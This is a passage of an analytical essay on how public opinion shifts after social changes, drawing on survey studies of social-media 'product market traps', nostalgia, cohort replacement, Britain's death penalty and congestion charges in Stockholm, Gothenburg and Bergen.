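Ordinary products can put people in a similar position. In 2009 only 35% of Americans, and 45% of those under 30, told Pew that social networking sites were a change for the better. Billions of people have since joined such sites. An economist would usually infer that users are better off, because otherwise they would leave.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this inference on more than 1,000 American college students. They asked users of TikTok and Instagram to put a price on going without the platform for four weeks in three situations:

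1. The student deactivates the account while everyone else carries on.
2. The student deactivates it, and the researchers also offer money to the other participating students at the same university to do so.
3. All participating students at the university deactivate their accounts, including the student who is answering.

The students had a financial reason to be honest. In the first situation, for example, a computer would choose a sum of money, and a student selected for the study would get that sum for leaving the platform only if it was at least as much as the student had asked for. Asking for too much meant possibly missing a payment that would have been worth taking. Asking for too little meant possibly having to leave for less than the platform was worth. In the third situation students could also give up money to make the shutdown happen. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in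 *Product market traps in social media*, report these averages for users:

| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student leaves | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| Others receive an offer to leave too | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participants leave | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Both platforms look very valuable to their users in the first row partly because it assumes that a student's friends stay. Part of the $55 reflects students' wish to avoid being the one who is absent while all their friends are there, and they would not miss out in this way if everyone left together. The researchers call this a "product market trap", in which people use a product because others do, although they would prefer that it did not exist.

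On this measure, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have been better off without the platform. Students who didn't use the platforms were willing to pay more than users to have them shut down. Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who wished the platform gone why they stayed. The most common main reason was fear of missing out, which 40% of these users gave for TikTok and 76% for Instagram.

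The researchers also asked students whether they would prefer to live in a world without the platform. Among Instagram users, 57% said yes, but only 33% of TikTok users did, far below the 60% who had put a negative value on it. Perhaps many students would enjoy a month off TikTok together but would not want to lose it for good. The experiment is good evidence that a large minority of users felt trapped, but whether most did is less clear. As a check, the researchers also asked about map apps. Only 5% wanted a world without those, so the students were evidently not just expressing a dislike of phones or technology companies.

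The sample may underrepresent people who couldn't bear to leave their accounts. In the 2023 version of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to give their account names and take part. Still, 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram. The students also thought there was only about a 45% chance that the mass deactivation of Instagram would happen. Their doubt probably didn't inflate the result, because those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less.

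In a separate survey, Bursztyn and colleagues found the same attitude towards luxury brands such as Gucci and Rolex. Of the people who had bought these brands for themselves, 44% would have preferred a world without those brands. They had no money at stake in their answers, but a handbag that people buy to keep up with their neighbours is a plausible example of the same problem.

The family that bought a car in 1928 was in the first of the three situations, because no one offered the town a price for all its cars.

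### Is life better than it was fifty years ago?

People give gloomier answers about life as a whole than about inventions. Pew Research Center found in 1999 that 63% of Americans thought their own lives were better than their family's had been in the 1950s, but only 44% thought that life in the United States had improved. Of those who thought the country had got worse, 69% named some form of moral breakdown, most often crime. The recorded rate of violent crime was indeed about three times what it had been in 1960. But the news also affected the answers, as opinions of American life dropped significantly after two students murdered thirteen people at Columbine High School in the middle of the fieldwork.

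More recent answers are more negative. In 2016, 46% of registered voters said life for people like them was worse than 50 years before, including 66% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats (The Washington Times, 2016). When Pew Research Center (2023) asked all adults, 58% said "worse". The two samples differ, so the 12-point rise is only a rough measure of the change in opinion.

Probably few people reached these answers by thinking carefully about 1966 or 1973. Audacy's *Americans say life is worse than it was 50 years ago* quotes an analysis of a similar 2017 Pew survey, in which views of the current economy strongly predicted answers about the past. Party matters as well. *On the Country's 250th Anniversary, the American People Are in a Sour Mood* (Smith, Cooperman and Deane, 2026) reports that 10% of Republicans were satisfied with the way things were going in January 2022, under President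 Biden, and 54% in January 2026, under President Trump. Among Democrats, satisfaction fell from 29% to 8%.

General judgements can also change much faster than a society does. The share of U.S. adults who agree that the country is in decline was 70% in 2023, 55% in 2025 and 70% again in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 70% of U.S. Adults Say Country Is in Decline* (2026). A country can get worse in a year, and 47% of adults in the latest survey said that rising prices were causing them serious financial problems. But a year of rising prices shouldn't change anyone's view of how the twentieth century turned out. Like the people on relief in 1939, these respondents were mostly describing the present.

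Answers to narrower comparisons are easier to interpret. In May 2026, 64% of adults thought that young people had a harder time finding a job than their parents' generation did, up from 39% in 2021 (Pew Research Center, *Majorities of Americans say key financial milestones are harder for today's young adults to reach*, 2026). The question was about the job market, which had changed in those five years, although the parents' experience had not.

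### How far can nostalgia be believed?

If people remember the past as better than it was, their complaints about the present are weak evidence that anything has gone wrong. Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, collected 177 questions about whether people were becoming less honest, kind or decent, which pollsters had asked some 220,000 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, most respondents said morality had declined. Respondents were about as likely to say so at the end of the period as at the beginning.

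If they had all been right, people's descriptions of those around them should have got worse decade by decade. Mastroianni and Gilbert therefore looked for questions about the present, such as whether respondents had been treated with respect the day before or had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue. They found 107 that pollsters had asked at least twice, ten or more years apart, between 1965 and 2020. The answers, from more than four million people, hardly changed.

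In another study, they asked 387 Americans to rate how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at different times, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.27 for 2021, 4.96 for the year the respondent turned 20, and 5.13 for the year the respondent was born. It was almost the same, 5.14, for 20 years before the respondent's birth. Both old and young respondents thought the decline had started around the time they were born.

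Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that two known biases could together produce this. People hear and notice more bad news than good about strangers, which makes the present look bad, while bad memories fade faster than good ones, which makes the past look good. If they are right, people should be less gloomy about those they know personally, and respondents were. They thought that people in general had become less kind and honest between 2005 and 2020, but that those they had known throughout those years had improved.

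The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, doubts that Mastroianni and Gilbert have shown morality to be stable. Most of their questions about the present cover only about 2000 to 2015, and just four of the American series go back to the 1960s or 1970s. In one of those four, the share of respondents saying that most people can be trusted fell from about 45% to 30% over some 50 years. Mastroianni and Gilbert treated this as negligible because the survey year explained less than 1% of the variance in the answers.

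Alexander is unsure about the statistics, but a short calculation supports the objection. Suppose that trust falls steadily from 45% to 30%. The variance due to the trend is 0.15² / 12, or about 0.002. The total variance of yes-or-no answers averaging 37.5% is 0.375 × 0.625, or about 0.23. The trend therefore explains only about 0.8% of the variance, even though one person in seven has stopped trusting others. People disagree with one another in every year, so the percentage would be tiny for almost any trend in opinion. Falling trust is still a change, whether it means that people behave worse or only that they have become more suspicious.

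Alexander also offers a different explanation for the pattern around people's birth years, which is that each generation judges by the standards it grew up with. Someone born in 1940 might have learned that morality meant going to church and waiting until marriage to have sex. By 2020 church membership had fallen from about 75% to 50%, and premarital sex had gone from unusual to normal. By that person's standards, morality really had declined. Older and younger people would then disagree because values had changed, even if everyone remembered the past accurately.

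Different standards probably account for some of the complaints in opinion polls, where "moral values" can mean almost anything. They are a weaker explanation for the studies that asked specifically about kindness and honesty, which people also valued in 1940. They also cannot explain mistakes about plain facts. Researchers at the University of Virginia asked a national sample about trends in measures such as the life expectancy of African American children, and *Study finds that Americans think things are worse than they are* (Kelly, 2023) reports that people were consistently too pessimistic.

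Even if the bias is strong, people who are nostalgic in general can still distinguish between changes when asked about each one separately. In the polls that Mastroianni and Gilbert collected, 59% of respondents said that the treatment of African Americans had improved. In 1999, 83% of Americans told Pew Research Center that life had got better for women since about 1950, and 65% said it had got worse for farmers.

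In 1939, 63% of respondents thought Americans used to be happier, but this is the kind of question people answer least reliably. Nobody had measured happiness in the 1890s, and a majority might well have given the same answer whatever the truth was. Their reluctance to go back is harder to explain by rosy memories, which should have made them more eager to return.

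## Did opponents change their minds, or were they replaced?

In 1936 Gallup asked Americans whether a married woman should earn money if she had a husband who could support her, and 82% said no. In 1999, 83% told Pew that women in the workplace had been a change for the better. Both results would be possible even if none of the opponents had changed their minds. Anyone old enough to vote in 1936 was at least 84 by 1999, and most of the people Gallup had questioned were dead.

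Whether opponents changed their minds or were replaced affects what the later majority's approval shows. The Americans of 1999 had lived with women's paid work, so their approval counts as later endorsement. But many of them had also grown up with it, so their answers show that people raised with the change liked it. The people who had feared it may have died still opposed to it. Someone who opposed a change, lived through it and then approved of it has at least known life before and after it, though they may have changed their mind for bad reasons.

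*Cohort replacement* is change in public opinion because older people die and younger people with different views take their place. A cohort is everyone born around the same time. Opinion can also change within cohorts, when adults change their minds. Most large shifts in opinion involve both, so researchers try to measure how much each contributed.

### Dividing up a rise in approval

In a hypothetical country, half the adults are old and half are young. A new practice has 20% approval among the old and 40% among the young, so 30% of all adults approve. Decades later, the old have died. Approval among the people who were young has risen to 50%, and approval among the new young half is 70%, so 60% of all adults approve.

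Approval among the survivors rose by 10 points, which added 5 points to the total because they are half the population. The other 25 points came from the other half, where a group with 20% approval was replaced by one with 70%. Overall approval doubled, but changed minds account for only a sixth of the rise. Out of every 60 people in favour at the end, as few as five may be former opponents.

Researchers can rarely make this count directly, because most surveys question different people each time. Many use a method that the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh set out in 1989, which estimates two rates from all the surveys together:

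- how much approval rises with each later year of birth, among people questioned in the same year;
- how much approval rises with each year that passes, among people born in the same year.

Multiplying the first rate by the rise in the population's average year of birth gives the change due to cohort replacement. Multiplying the second rate by the length of the period gives the change within cohorts.

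In the imaginary country, each generation was 20 points more favourable than the one before, and the generation present throughout moved by 10 points. Firebaugh's method therefore attributes 10 points of the rise to change within cohorts and 20 to replacement, where the direct count gave 5 and 25. The method assumes that the new young half shared in the 10-point movement, although they were not adults when it began. This is a reasonable way to describe a general shift in opinion, but it exaggerates how much of the rise came from people who were adults at the start. The exaggeration grows over longer periods, as fewer of those people survive.

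The method also can't separate out the effects of aging. If people tend to become less tolerant with age, for instance, both figures will include some of that effect.

### Same-sex relationships

Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, applied Firebaugh's method to 39,772 answers from the General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults that began in 1972. They counted only people who said that sexual relations between two adults of the same sex were "not wrong at all". That share rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. In percentage points, the rise divides up as follows:

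| Period | Total rise | Within cohorts | Cohort replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | 3.5 | −4.6 | 4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | about 17 | 9.6 | 4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | about 27 | 21.0 | 8.2 |
| 1973–2018 | about 47 | 27.2 | 17.4 |

Over the whole period, change within cohorts accounts for 58% of the rise and cohort replacement for 37%. The two shares don't add up to 100% because the method fits straight lines to a trend that was not straight.

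Before 1991, people entering adulthood were more tolerant, but those who were already adults became less accepting, so overall opinion hardly moved. Kranjac and Wagmiller suggest that these older cohorts grew less tolerant as they aged. Age can't be the whole explanation, though, because they became more accepting after 1991, when they were older still.

Despite the figure of 58%, most of the rise did not come from Americans who had disapproved in 1973. Anyone who was an adult then was at least 63 by 2018, and people that age or older made up less than a quarter of all adults. Even if they had moved by the full 27 points, they would have added only about six points to the total. Some of the people who changed their minds came of age in the 1980s and disapproved at first.

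The years after 2002 are better evidence that people changed their minds, because roughly seven in ten of the adults of 2018 were already adults in 2002. If their views moved by the average of 21 points, they contributed about 15 of the 27 points, which is more than half even on the stricter count.

Support for same-sex marriage rose so quickly that replacement cannot have been the main cause. The Society Pages' *Same Sex, Different Attitudes* quotes Pew polls in which 34% of Americans were in favour in 2003 and 49% in 2013. Fewer than one in five adults are replaced in ten years. For replacement alone to produce a 15-point rise, support among new adults would have had to be more than 75 points higher than among those who had died. If 10% of those who died had been in favour, over 85% of the new adults would have had to be, and no poll of the time found support that high among young Americans.

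Studies that separate changes of mind from generational replacement agree that many former opponents of same-sex marriage changed their minds. The sociologist Dawn Baunach attributed about a third of the change in views between 1988 and 2006 to younger generations replacing older ones. *Increased Support for Same-sex Marriage in the US* (2020) used answers from 13,483 adults surveyed in 1988 and from 2004 to 2018, and found that support rose from 11.1% mainly because views changed among people of all ages.

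### Interracial marriage and women's work

Far fewer people seem to have changed their minds about women's work. In *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, Hout (2022) examined 283 questions that the General Social Survey had asked over periods of at least twenty years between 1972 and 2018. For each question, he measured how closely the answers were tied to birth cohort, controlling for survey year, and to survey year, controlling for birth cohort, on a scale from 0 (no connection) to 1 (a perfect connection). The cohort score was higher for 195 of the questions.

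| Opinion | Tied to birth cohort | Tied to year of survey |
|---|---|---|
| Approving of same-sex marriage | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Objecting to a close relative marrying a Black person | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Preferring that men earn and women keep house | 0.29 | 0.09 |

These scores are correlations, so squaring them gives the share of the variation in people's answers that each factor explains, not its share of the change. Birth cohort and survey year explain equal amounts for same-sex marriage. Cohort explains about twice as much as survey year for interracial marriage and about ten times as much for women's work.

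In 1972, over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage, five years after the Supreme Court had ruled such laws unconstitutional (Kiley and Vaisey 2020, *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*). Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. Downey, in *You Would Choose Now*, finds that opposition fell from each generation to the next and also fell over time after allowing for the changing mix of generations. So some opponents did change their minds, although the difference between generations was larger. Some may also have kept their objections but stopped voicing them, which a survey can't easily distinguish from a change of mind.

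The Society Pages, a sociology website, published an analysis of survey answers about women's roles from 1977 to 2016. It found that in 1977 the gap between Baby Boomers and the generation that had fought the Second World War was already nearly as large as the whole change in views over the next four decades. Progress towards equality stalled in the 1990s. When it resumed, views within each generation changed very little, and most of the further change came from the oldest people leaving the survey and millennials entering it.

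None of this covers the years just after 1936, when the opponents in Gallup's poll were still alive. In 1972, the General Social Survey asked almost the same question about married women, and nearly two thirds of Americans approved. By then, people old enough to have answered Gallup in 1936 made up little more than a quarter of adults. Even if none of them had changed their minds, approval of about 80% among younger adults would have produced this result. Some probably had, particularly those who had objected in 1936 because jobs were scarce and they thought a wife's wages should go to a man with a family, but how many is unknown.

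### Asking the same people again

Comparing cohorts shows only indirectly whether people change their minds. A panel study is more direct because researchers ask the same people the same questions again. But people often give different answers without having changed their minds. They may have misheard the question, may have no firm view, or may be reacting to something in the news that they will soon forget.

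To deal with this, Kiley and Vaisey used General Social Survey panels that interviewed the same people three times, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. If people's changes of mind last, their answers in the second interview should predict those in the third better than their answers in the first do. If people have a settled view and their answers only vary around it, the first and second interviews should predict the third equally well. Of the 183 items, 75, or about 40%, showed no sign of lasting change, and most of the others showed only a little.

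Kiley and Vaisey illustrate this with a question about whether a woman who is pregnant as a result of rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it in all three interviews, 257 gave a different answer in the second than in the first. If all of these changes had been temporary, about half of the 257, or 129, should have repeated the new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. They conclude that about 18 people, or less than 1% of the sample, showed a lasting change.

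This is probably too low. People who have changed for good will all repeat the new answer, so only the rest should split evenly. If *x* people changed for good, then *x* + (257 − *x*) / 2 = 147, so *x* = 37. That is twice as many, but still only 1.6% of the sample.

In a second analysis, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) treated each question in each panel as a separate case, for a total of 536. A model of settled views fitted the answers better in 71% of cases and a model of lasting change in 16%, while the rest were inconclusive. The only three items that showed lasting change in every panel were reading a newspaper, owning a gun and going to a bar, none of which is an opinion.

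Young adults are a partial exception. Kiley and Vaisey found that only people aged 30 or under showed lasting change in whether they thought most people could be trusted and whether they called themselves liberal or conservative. This fits the idea that people form many of their views early and then keep them, as cohort replacement requires. But most of the items with some lasting change showed no consistent difference between younger and older people.

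Each panel lasted only four years, which is too short to conclude that adults hardly ever change their minds. If 1% of adults changed their minds for good every two years, all in the same direction, opinion would shift by 20 points in forty years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which uses six panels that ran for much longer, points to growing evidence that people's attitudes change after major life events. A four-year panel would miss many of these events.

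Kiley and Vaisey's first method also can't detect a change that everyone shares. If every respondent became slightly more favourable to something, the calculation would treat this as a shift in the average and show no individual change. This may explain why they found little lasting change in individual views on legalising marijuana, and inferred that the recent rise in support came mainly from cohort replacement. In Hout's longer series, however, answers on marijuana were tied to the year of the survey at least as closely as to birth cohort, with scores of 0.19 for year and 0.18 for cohort.

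Opinions on gay rights are the clearest exception to the general stability. All six questions about them showed lasting change. Kiley and Vaisey had expected this because leading Democrats and some Republicans were publicly changing their own positions during those years. Lee and Mutz (2018), in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, used a separate national panel from 2008 to 2016 and also concluded that support had risen too fast for generational replacement to be the only cause.

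Whether people change their minds may depend on whether they can talk about the subject. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* (2024) reports the pattern in its title. Someone who never hears an acquaintance defend the other side has little occasion to reconsider. Same-sex relationships were once very hard to discuss, and many people began to change their minds about them at about the time more gay people were open about their lives. The timing is suggestive, but this is only one case, and several other things changed in the same years.

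### Britain after the last hanging

In each of the American examples, a majority eventually approved. Britain's abolition of the death penalty is a harder test, because Parliament acted against the wishes of most voters and the public took about fifty years to agree.

Britain's last two hangings took place on 13 August 1964. On 21 December, the House of Commons voted 355 to 170 for a bill to end hanging for murder, according to Hansard's *Murder (Abolition of Death Penalty)*. A poll that month found that 67% of the public wanted to keep the death penalty. Homans writes in *Swinging Sixties* that abolition did not reflect any great change in public opinion, although people often remember it as typical of a more permissive decade.

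The 1965 law abolishing hanging would lapse after five years unless Parliament renewed it. By 1966, 82% of the public wanted hanging back. In 1969 the Home Secretary, James Callaghan, nevertheless asked the Commons to make abolition permanent. According to Time's *Sacking the Hangman*, he argued that Parliament sometimes has to "act in advance of public opinion and give a lead". The Commons agreed by 343 to 185.

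The public did not follow for a long time. These are some of the polls, which used different questions:

| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| 1969 | 29% wanted the death penalty back for all murders, 55% for some, 13% for none |
| 1986 | 74% thought it the most appropriate sentence for some crimes |
| 1990 | 32% wanted it back for all murders, 49% for some, 18% for none |
| 1993 | 74% thought it the most appropriate sentence for some crimes |
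| 2014 | 48% thought it the most appropriate sentence for some crimes |
| 2022 | 40% supported the death penalty, 50% opposed it |

The 1969 and 1990 polls come from *Is support for capital punishment growing?*, a review by AMSR, a British archive of market and social research. The two polls offered similar choices, and the share wanting no return to hanging rose by only five points in 21 years. The other figures up to 2014 come from the British Social Attitudes survey, as reported in The Conversation's *Support for the death penalty drops to lowest recorded level in Britain* and Stone's (2015) *For the first time ever, most British people do not support the death penalty*. YouGov supplied the 2022 figures.

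The sociologist Matteo Tiratelli does not think opinion stood still for so long. In the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Sixty years of public opinion about crime and punishment*, he combines many survey questions and finds that opposition to abolition fell steadily from the 1960s onwards. He puts it at more than 80% of the public at the start of that decade and 61% by 1970. The 61% figure is hard to reconcile with the 1969 poll, in which 84% wanted hanging back for at least some murders. Combining questions uses more evidence, but a series that keeps the same wording is safer for judging when opinion moved. In one such series, British Social Attitudes, the figure was the same in 1993 as in 1986.

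After nearly thirty years without executions, about three quarters of people in Britain still thought execution right for some crimes. A man who was 45 in 1964 and supported hanging would have been 74 in 1993. If he was typical, he had lived with abolition for most of his adult life and still did not endorse it.

After 1993, support for the death penalty fell by 26 points in about two decades, while crime was also falling. Only about a third of adults were replaced in that time, so for replacement alone to explain the fall, support among new adults would have had to be almost 80 points lower than among those who had died. The real gap was much smaller. In a 2022 YouGov poll, 54% of people over 65 supported the death penalty, compared with 22% of those aged 18 to 24. If the gap between those who died and the new adults was similar, replacement would account for about 11 of the 26 points, and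 changed minds for most of the rest.

Even among people over 65 in that poll, most had grown up after the last hanging or were young when it took place, so they were not defending a practice they had known as adults. Support also depends heavily on the crime. AMSR notes that in 2022, 55% of the public still favoured execution for people who had committed several murders.

The decline may not continue. In January 2025, after a court sentenced a teenager for murdering three girls in Southport, 55% of Britons told the pollster More in Common they wanted the death penalty back for certain crimes. Support was up from 50% in autumn 2023 and was highest among millennials (Saunders, 2025, *Majority of British public support bringing back the death penalty*). Generational replacement can't shift opinion by five points in little more than a year, and in Britain it should have been lowering support.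 If the rise is real, some people who had never lived under the death penalty came to support it.

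## Why do people come to approve of changes they opposed?

Support for same-sex marriage rose too fast to be explained by younger generations replacing older ones, so many Americans must have changed their minds. Polls can show how many did, but rarely why. Three common explanations make different predictions.

The simplest explanation is that people expected bad effects, or doubted the good ones, and learned from experience that they were wrong. If so, approval should rise as people's beliefs about the effects become more favorable, and it shouldn't rise if the effects are as bad as they feared.

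Another explanation is *status quo bias*, a preference for the present arrangement because it is the present one. If people have this bias, approval should rise once a change is in place, even among those who expect the same effects as before. One possible cause of this bias is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Suppose a new road charge costs a driver $2 a trip and saves time that the driver values at $1.50, and that losses count double. Before the charge, the driver opposes it because the loss feels like $4 and the gain is only $1.50. Once the charge is in place, the driver opposes abolishing it because that would save $2 but bring a loss of time that feels like $3. The same reversal occurs for anyone who values the time at between $1 and $4.

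The third explanation is *rationalisation*, which means coming to see an outcome as better because it has happened or cannot be avoided. It should begin when people become sure that a change is coming, and it should be strongest among those with the most to lose, since they most need comfort. They may also adjust their memories to fit their new view.

Road charges are a good test of these explanations because they start on a known day and researchers have often surveyed people before and after.

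### Stockholm's congestion charge

Before Sweden's 2002 elections, Stockholm's Social Democratic mayor promised that the city would have no road tolls. The party won, but nationally it needed the Greens, who demanded a full-scale trial of congestion charging in return for their support. The opposition was furious about the broken promise and called for a referendum, which it expected to win.

The trial began in January 2006. Drivers paid 10 to 20 kronor, about €1 to €2, each time they drove into or out of the inner city on a weekday between 6.30 am and 6.30 pm. Traffic across the boundary fell by about 22%, and congestion by 30 to 50%. The city ended the trial before the referendum that September, in which 53% voted to keep the charge. The parties that had opposed it won the election on the same day, but they brought it back in 2007 and by 2013 had agreed to raise it.

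Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, compares six surveys, each of at least 1,600 people. These are the results in per cent, leaving undecided voters out of the first row:

| | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would vote for the charge | 43 | 34 | 53 | 65 | 67 | 68 |
| Think it cuts congestion a lot | 25 | 19 | 31 | 31 | 15 | 22 |
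| Think it cuts congestion somewhat | 56 | 59 | 53 | 55 | 62 | 53 |
| Think it has no effect | 19 | 22 | 17 | 14 | 24 | 24 |

Changed beliefs about congestion seem to explain only part of the rise in support, although Swedish commentators mostly attributed it to learning, since the roads had visibly cleared and opinion had turned soon afterwards. In 2005, 63% of people who expected a large effect supported the charge. Among those who expected some effect, support was 35% at its lowest. Between 2005 and 2006, the share who believed in a large effect rose by 12 points. If moving from the second group to the first made people 28 points more likely to support the charge, this would have added three or four points to total support. The fall in the number expecting no effect might have added one or two more, but support rose by 19 points.

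Support rose by another 12 points by 2007, while belief in a large effect stayed the same. By 2011 that belief had fallen back to about its 2004 level, yet support was 25 points higher than in 2004. Traffic counts showed that the reduction had lasted, so people were becoming less aware of the charge's main benefit even as they came to like it more. Support more than tripled from its lowest point even among people who said the charge did nothing for congestion, so they can't have changed their minds because of clearer roads.

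These comparisons have some weaknesses. What people meant by "some" effect may have changed as they got used to emptier roads, and in 2011 the researchers asked a slightly different question, about what would happen if the charge were abolished. People's stated beliefs also partly reflected their interests. In 2006, 45% of people without a car said the charge had cut congestion a lot, compared with 15% of drivers who paid it often, although those drivers used the roads nearly every day. Some opponents probably doubted the effects because they disliked the charge, which makes the link between belief and support look stronger than it was.

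Rationalisation has trouble with Stockholm too. This is the share who would vote for the charge, in per cent, according to how much people drove across the boundary:

| | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No car | 68 | 62 | 77 | 83 |
| Car owners who never paid | 47 | 32 | 53 | 69 |
| Occasional payers | 29 | 24 | 44 | 63 |
| Frequent payers | 21 | 15 | 30 | 53 |

From 2005 to 2011, support for the charge rose by 38 points among drivers who paid often and by 37 points among car owners who never paid. Rationalisation doesn't explain the second rise, because those car owners had no payments to justify. Measured from 2004, the rise was larger among those who paid, which fits rationalisation better, but the people in each group changed over time. Eliasson grouped drivers in the pre-trial figures by what they would have paid if they had kept to their usual habits, but grouped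 those in the 2011 figures by how often they actually crossed the charging boundary. Drivers who resented the charge most could therefore have left the group of frequent payers by taking the train.

Support rose in every group, as status quo bias predicts. The bias explains the referendum less well, because the charge was off when people voted and a preference for the existing arrangement would have favoured leaving it off. Perhaps the bias was weak because voters had lived with both arrangements in the same year.

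Eliasson mentions status quo bias but prefers an explanation from social psychology. Few people have a settled view on how to allocate road space, so they judge it by their views on a more familiar question. In 2005 the familiar questions were whether politicians may break promises and whether driving is wrong, and even car owners who would never have to pay the congestion charge turned against it. After the referendum, every major party accepted the charge, and the government set aside the revenue for a new motorway. The charge then became a technical matter like a speed limit, which people judge by whether it works.

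Part of this change was reasonable. Someone who objected in 2005 because the mayor had broken a promise had much less reason to object once the voters had approved the charge. They could change sides without learning anything about traffic and without being biased.

*Determinants of congestion pricing acceptability* (2014) compares Stockholm with Helsinki and Lyon, which had no road charge. It reports that support for charges was much higher in Stockholm, even after allowing for other differences, but that before the trial there, Stockholmers had thought much the same as people in the other two cities.

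### Forgotten opinions

Many people don't know that they changed their minds, so researchers can't simply ask them why. In Stockholm, the share of respondents who would vote yes, with the undecided included in the total, rose from 30% in 2005 to 49% in 2006. In the 2006 survey, 29% said they had become more positive that year. When the researchers asked about 2006 again in 2007, only 13% said so.

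The two surveys questioned different people, and the first covered the whole county while the second covered only the city. These differences can't explain the gap, because 13% is less than the 19-point growth in the yes vote. Eliasson concludes that more than half of those who had become more positive no longer knew that they had. Research on elections also shows that people often misreport their past votes in ways that match their present views.

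Stockholmers were no better at noticing changes in their own driving. In spring 2006, three quarters of car owners said the charge had not changed how often they drove across the boundary. Together, the answers imply a 5 to 10% fall in private car trips, but the actual fall was about 30%. A standard transport model, which assumes that people weigh time against money, had predicted the drop in traffic more accurately than drivers reported it afterwards.

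When people forget that they opposed a change, it looks less controversial than it was. If a Stockholmer had asked friends in 2007 whether they had ever opposed the charge, fewer would have said yes than had actually opposed it. Because people forget, their own accounts of why they changed their minds are also weak evidence for any of the three explanations, so researchers need to record opinions before a change happens.

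### Gothenburg and Bergen

Gothenburg introduced a congestion charge in January 2013. For *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2014) ran postal surveys before and after the charge began. They measured how far its costs and benefits had differed from what people expected, how people felt about the use of the revenue, and whether their views on taxation, fairness and the environment had changed. They concluded that status quo bias was the main cause of the rise in support. Some of the factors they measured contributed a little, but none of the rise came from benefits being larger than people had expected.

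This is stronger evidence than Stockholm's because the researchers set out to measure the rival causes. It is also compatible with *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Congestion Charges on Public Opinion*, which found that car owners' attitudes in Gothenburg depended more on whether they expected good effects and thought the charge fair than on how much they paid. Those beliefs may explain why some drivers like the charge more than others do, without explaining why drivers in general came to like it more.

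Support for the congestion charge in Gothenburg never reached Stockholm's level. *The Swedish Congestion Charges* (Börjesson and Kristoffersson, 2017) puts it at just over 30% in 2011 and 27% shortly before the charge began. In a September 2014 referendum, 55% voted to abolish the charge, but the city kept it. A poll that autumn found 51% in favour, but 22% of respondents were undecided and may have leaned against it.

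The two cities' figures are not directly comparable. The Stockholm surveys asked how people would vote in a referendum, while the Gothenburg polls asked how positive or negative people felt about the charge as part of the financing for a package of transport projects. The largest of these projects was a rail tunnel whose estimated benefits were less than half its cost, so someone could easily dislike the charge because of the tunnel.

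Support began to fall after the city raised the charge in 2015 to help pay for the package. By then the charge was more established than in 2013, so status quo bias alone should have increased support. The bias may have added some support earlier, but it did not stop people from turning against a charge that cost more and funded a package they doubted.

In Bergen, Norway, opinion hardly changed. The city had charged drivers a flat toll since 1986. In February 2016 it raised the toll by 80% during rush hour and cut it by 24% at other times. Delays fell, saving drivers a total of more than 7,000 hours a day. *Explaining public acceptance of congestion charging* reports five telephone surveys of at least 600 people each, two before the change and three after. On a scale from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive), average support was 3.85 before and 3.78 after, a difference that could easily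 be due to chance.

Learning and status quo bias should both have raised support. The researchers suggest that after thirty years of argument about tolls, most people in Bergen had already made up their minds. A new price for an existing toll may also be too small a change to create a new status quo. The local results show a faint sign of learning, since support rose most in the northern suburbs, where delays had fallen most, and fell in the west, where delays had fallen least. With only four areas to compare, this could be a coincidence.

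### Certain and uncertain restrictions

Psychologists have tested rationalisation more directly. Some studies had found that people make the best of restrictions, while others had found that people resist them and want the forbidden thing more. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons suspected in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012) that people's response depends on whether the restriction is certain.

In their first experiment, 76 students read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing else. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that it would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Students told the law was certain favoured lower limits more than the first group did, while those told it was merely likely favoured them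 less. Both effects appeared only among frequent drivers, with standardised effects of 0.41 and −0.40.

The second experiment tested whether the students had taken certainty as a sign that nobody objected to the law and that it was therefore good. In it, 258 Americans read about a ban on using a phone while driving, either in the United States or in India. Compared with people who had read about no ban, those who read that a ban was certain in their own country said that using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them. Those who read that it was only likely said it mattered more, even when the chance of its failing was small. News of a ban in India had no such effect, although it gave the same hints about whether the law was good.

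The experiments are neat but small, with about 25 people per group in the first and 32 in the second. Several results only just reached statistical significance, and one narrowly missed it. In 2015 a large group of psychologists reported repeating 100 studies published in 2008, some in the journal that later published this work. Only 36% of the repeats gave a significant result.

Kristin Laurin then looked for the same thing outside the laboratory. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) describes three field studies of what happens in the few days when an expected change becomes real:

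- San Francisco banned the sale of plastic water bottles in 2014. Laurin surveyed 29 residents just before the ban took effect and 50 others the following week. The second group was more favourable to it.
- Ontario banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios in 2015. A total of 248 smokers first said how much of their smoking they did in such places. Laurin asked 127 of them again two days before the ban and the other 121 two days after it. Those asked before the ban gave much the same answers as at first, but those asked after it said they had smoked less in the banned places than they had originally reported.
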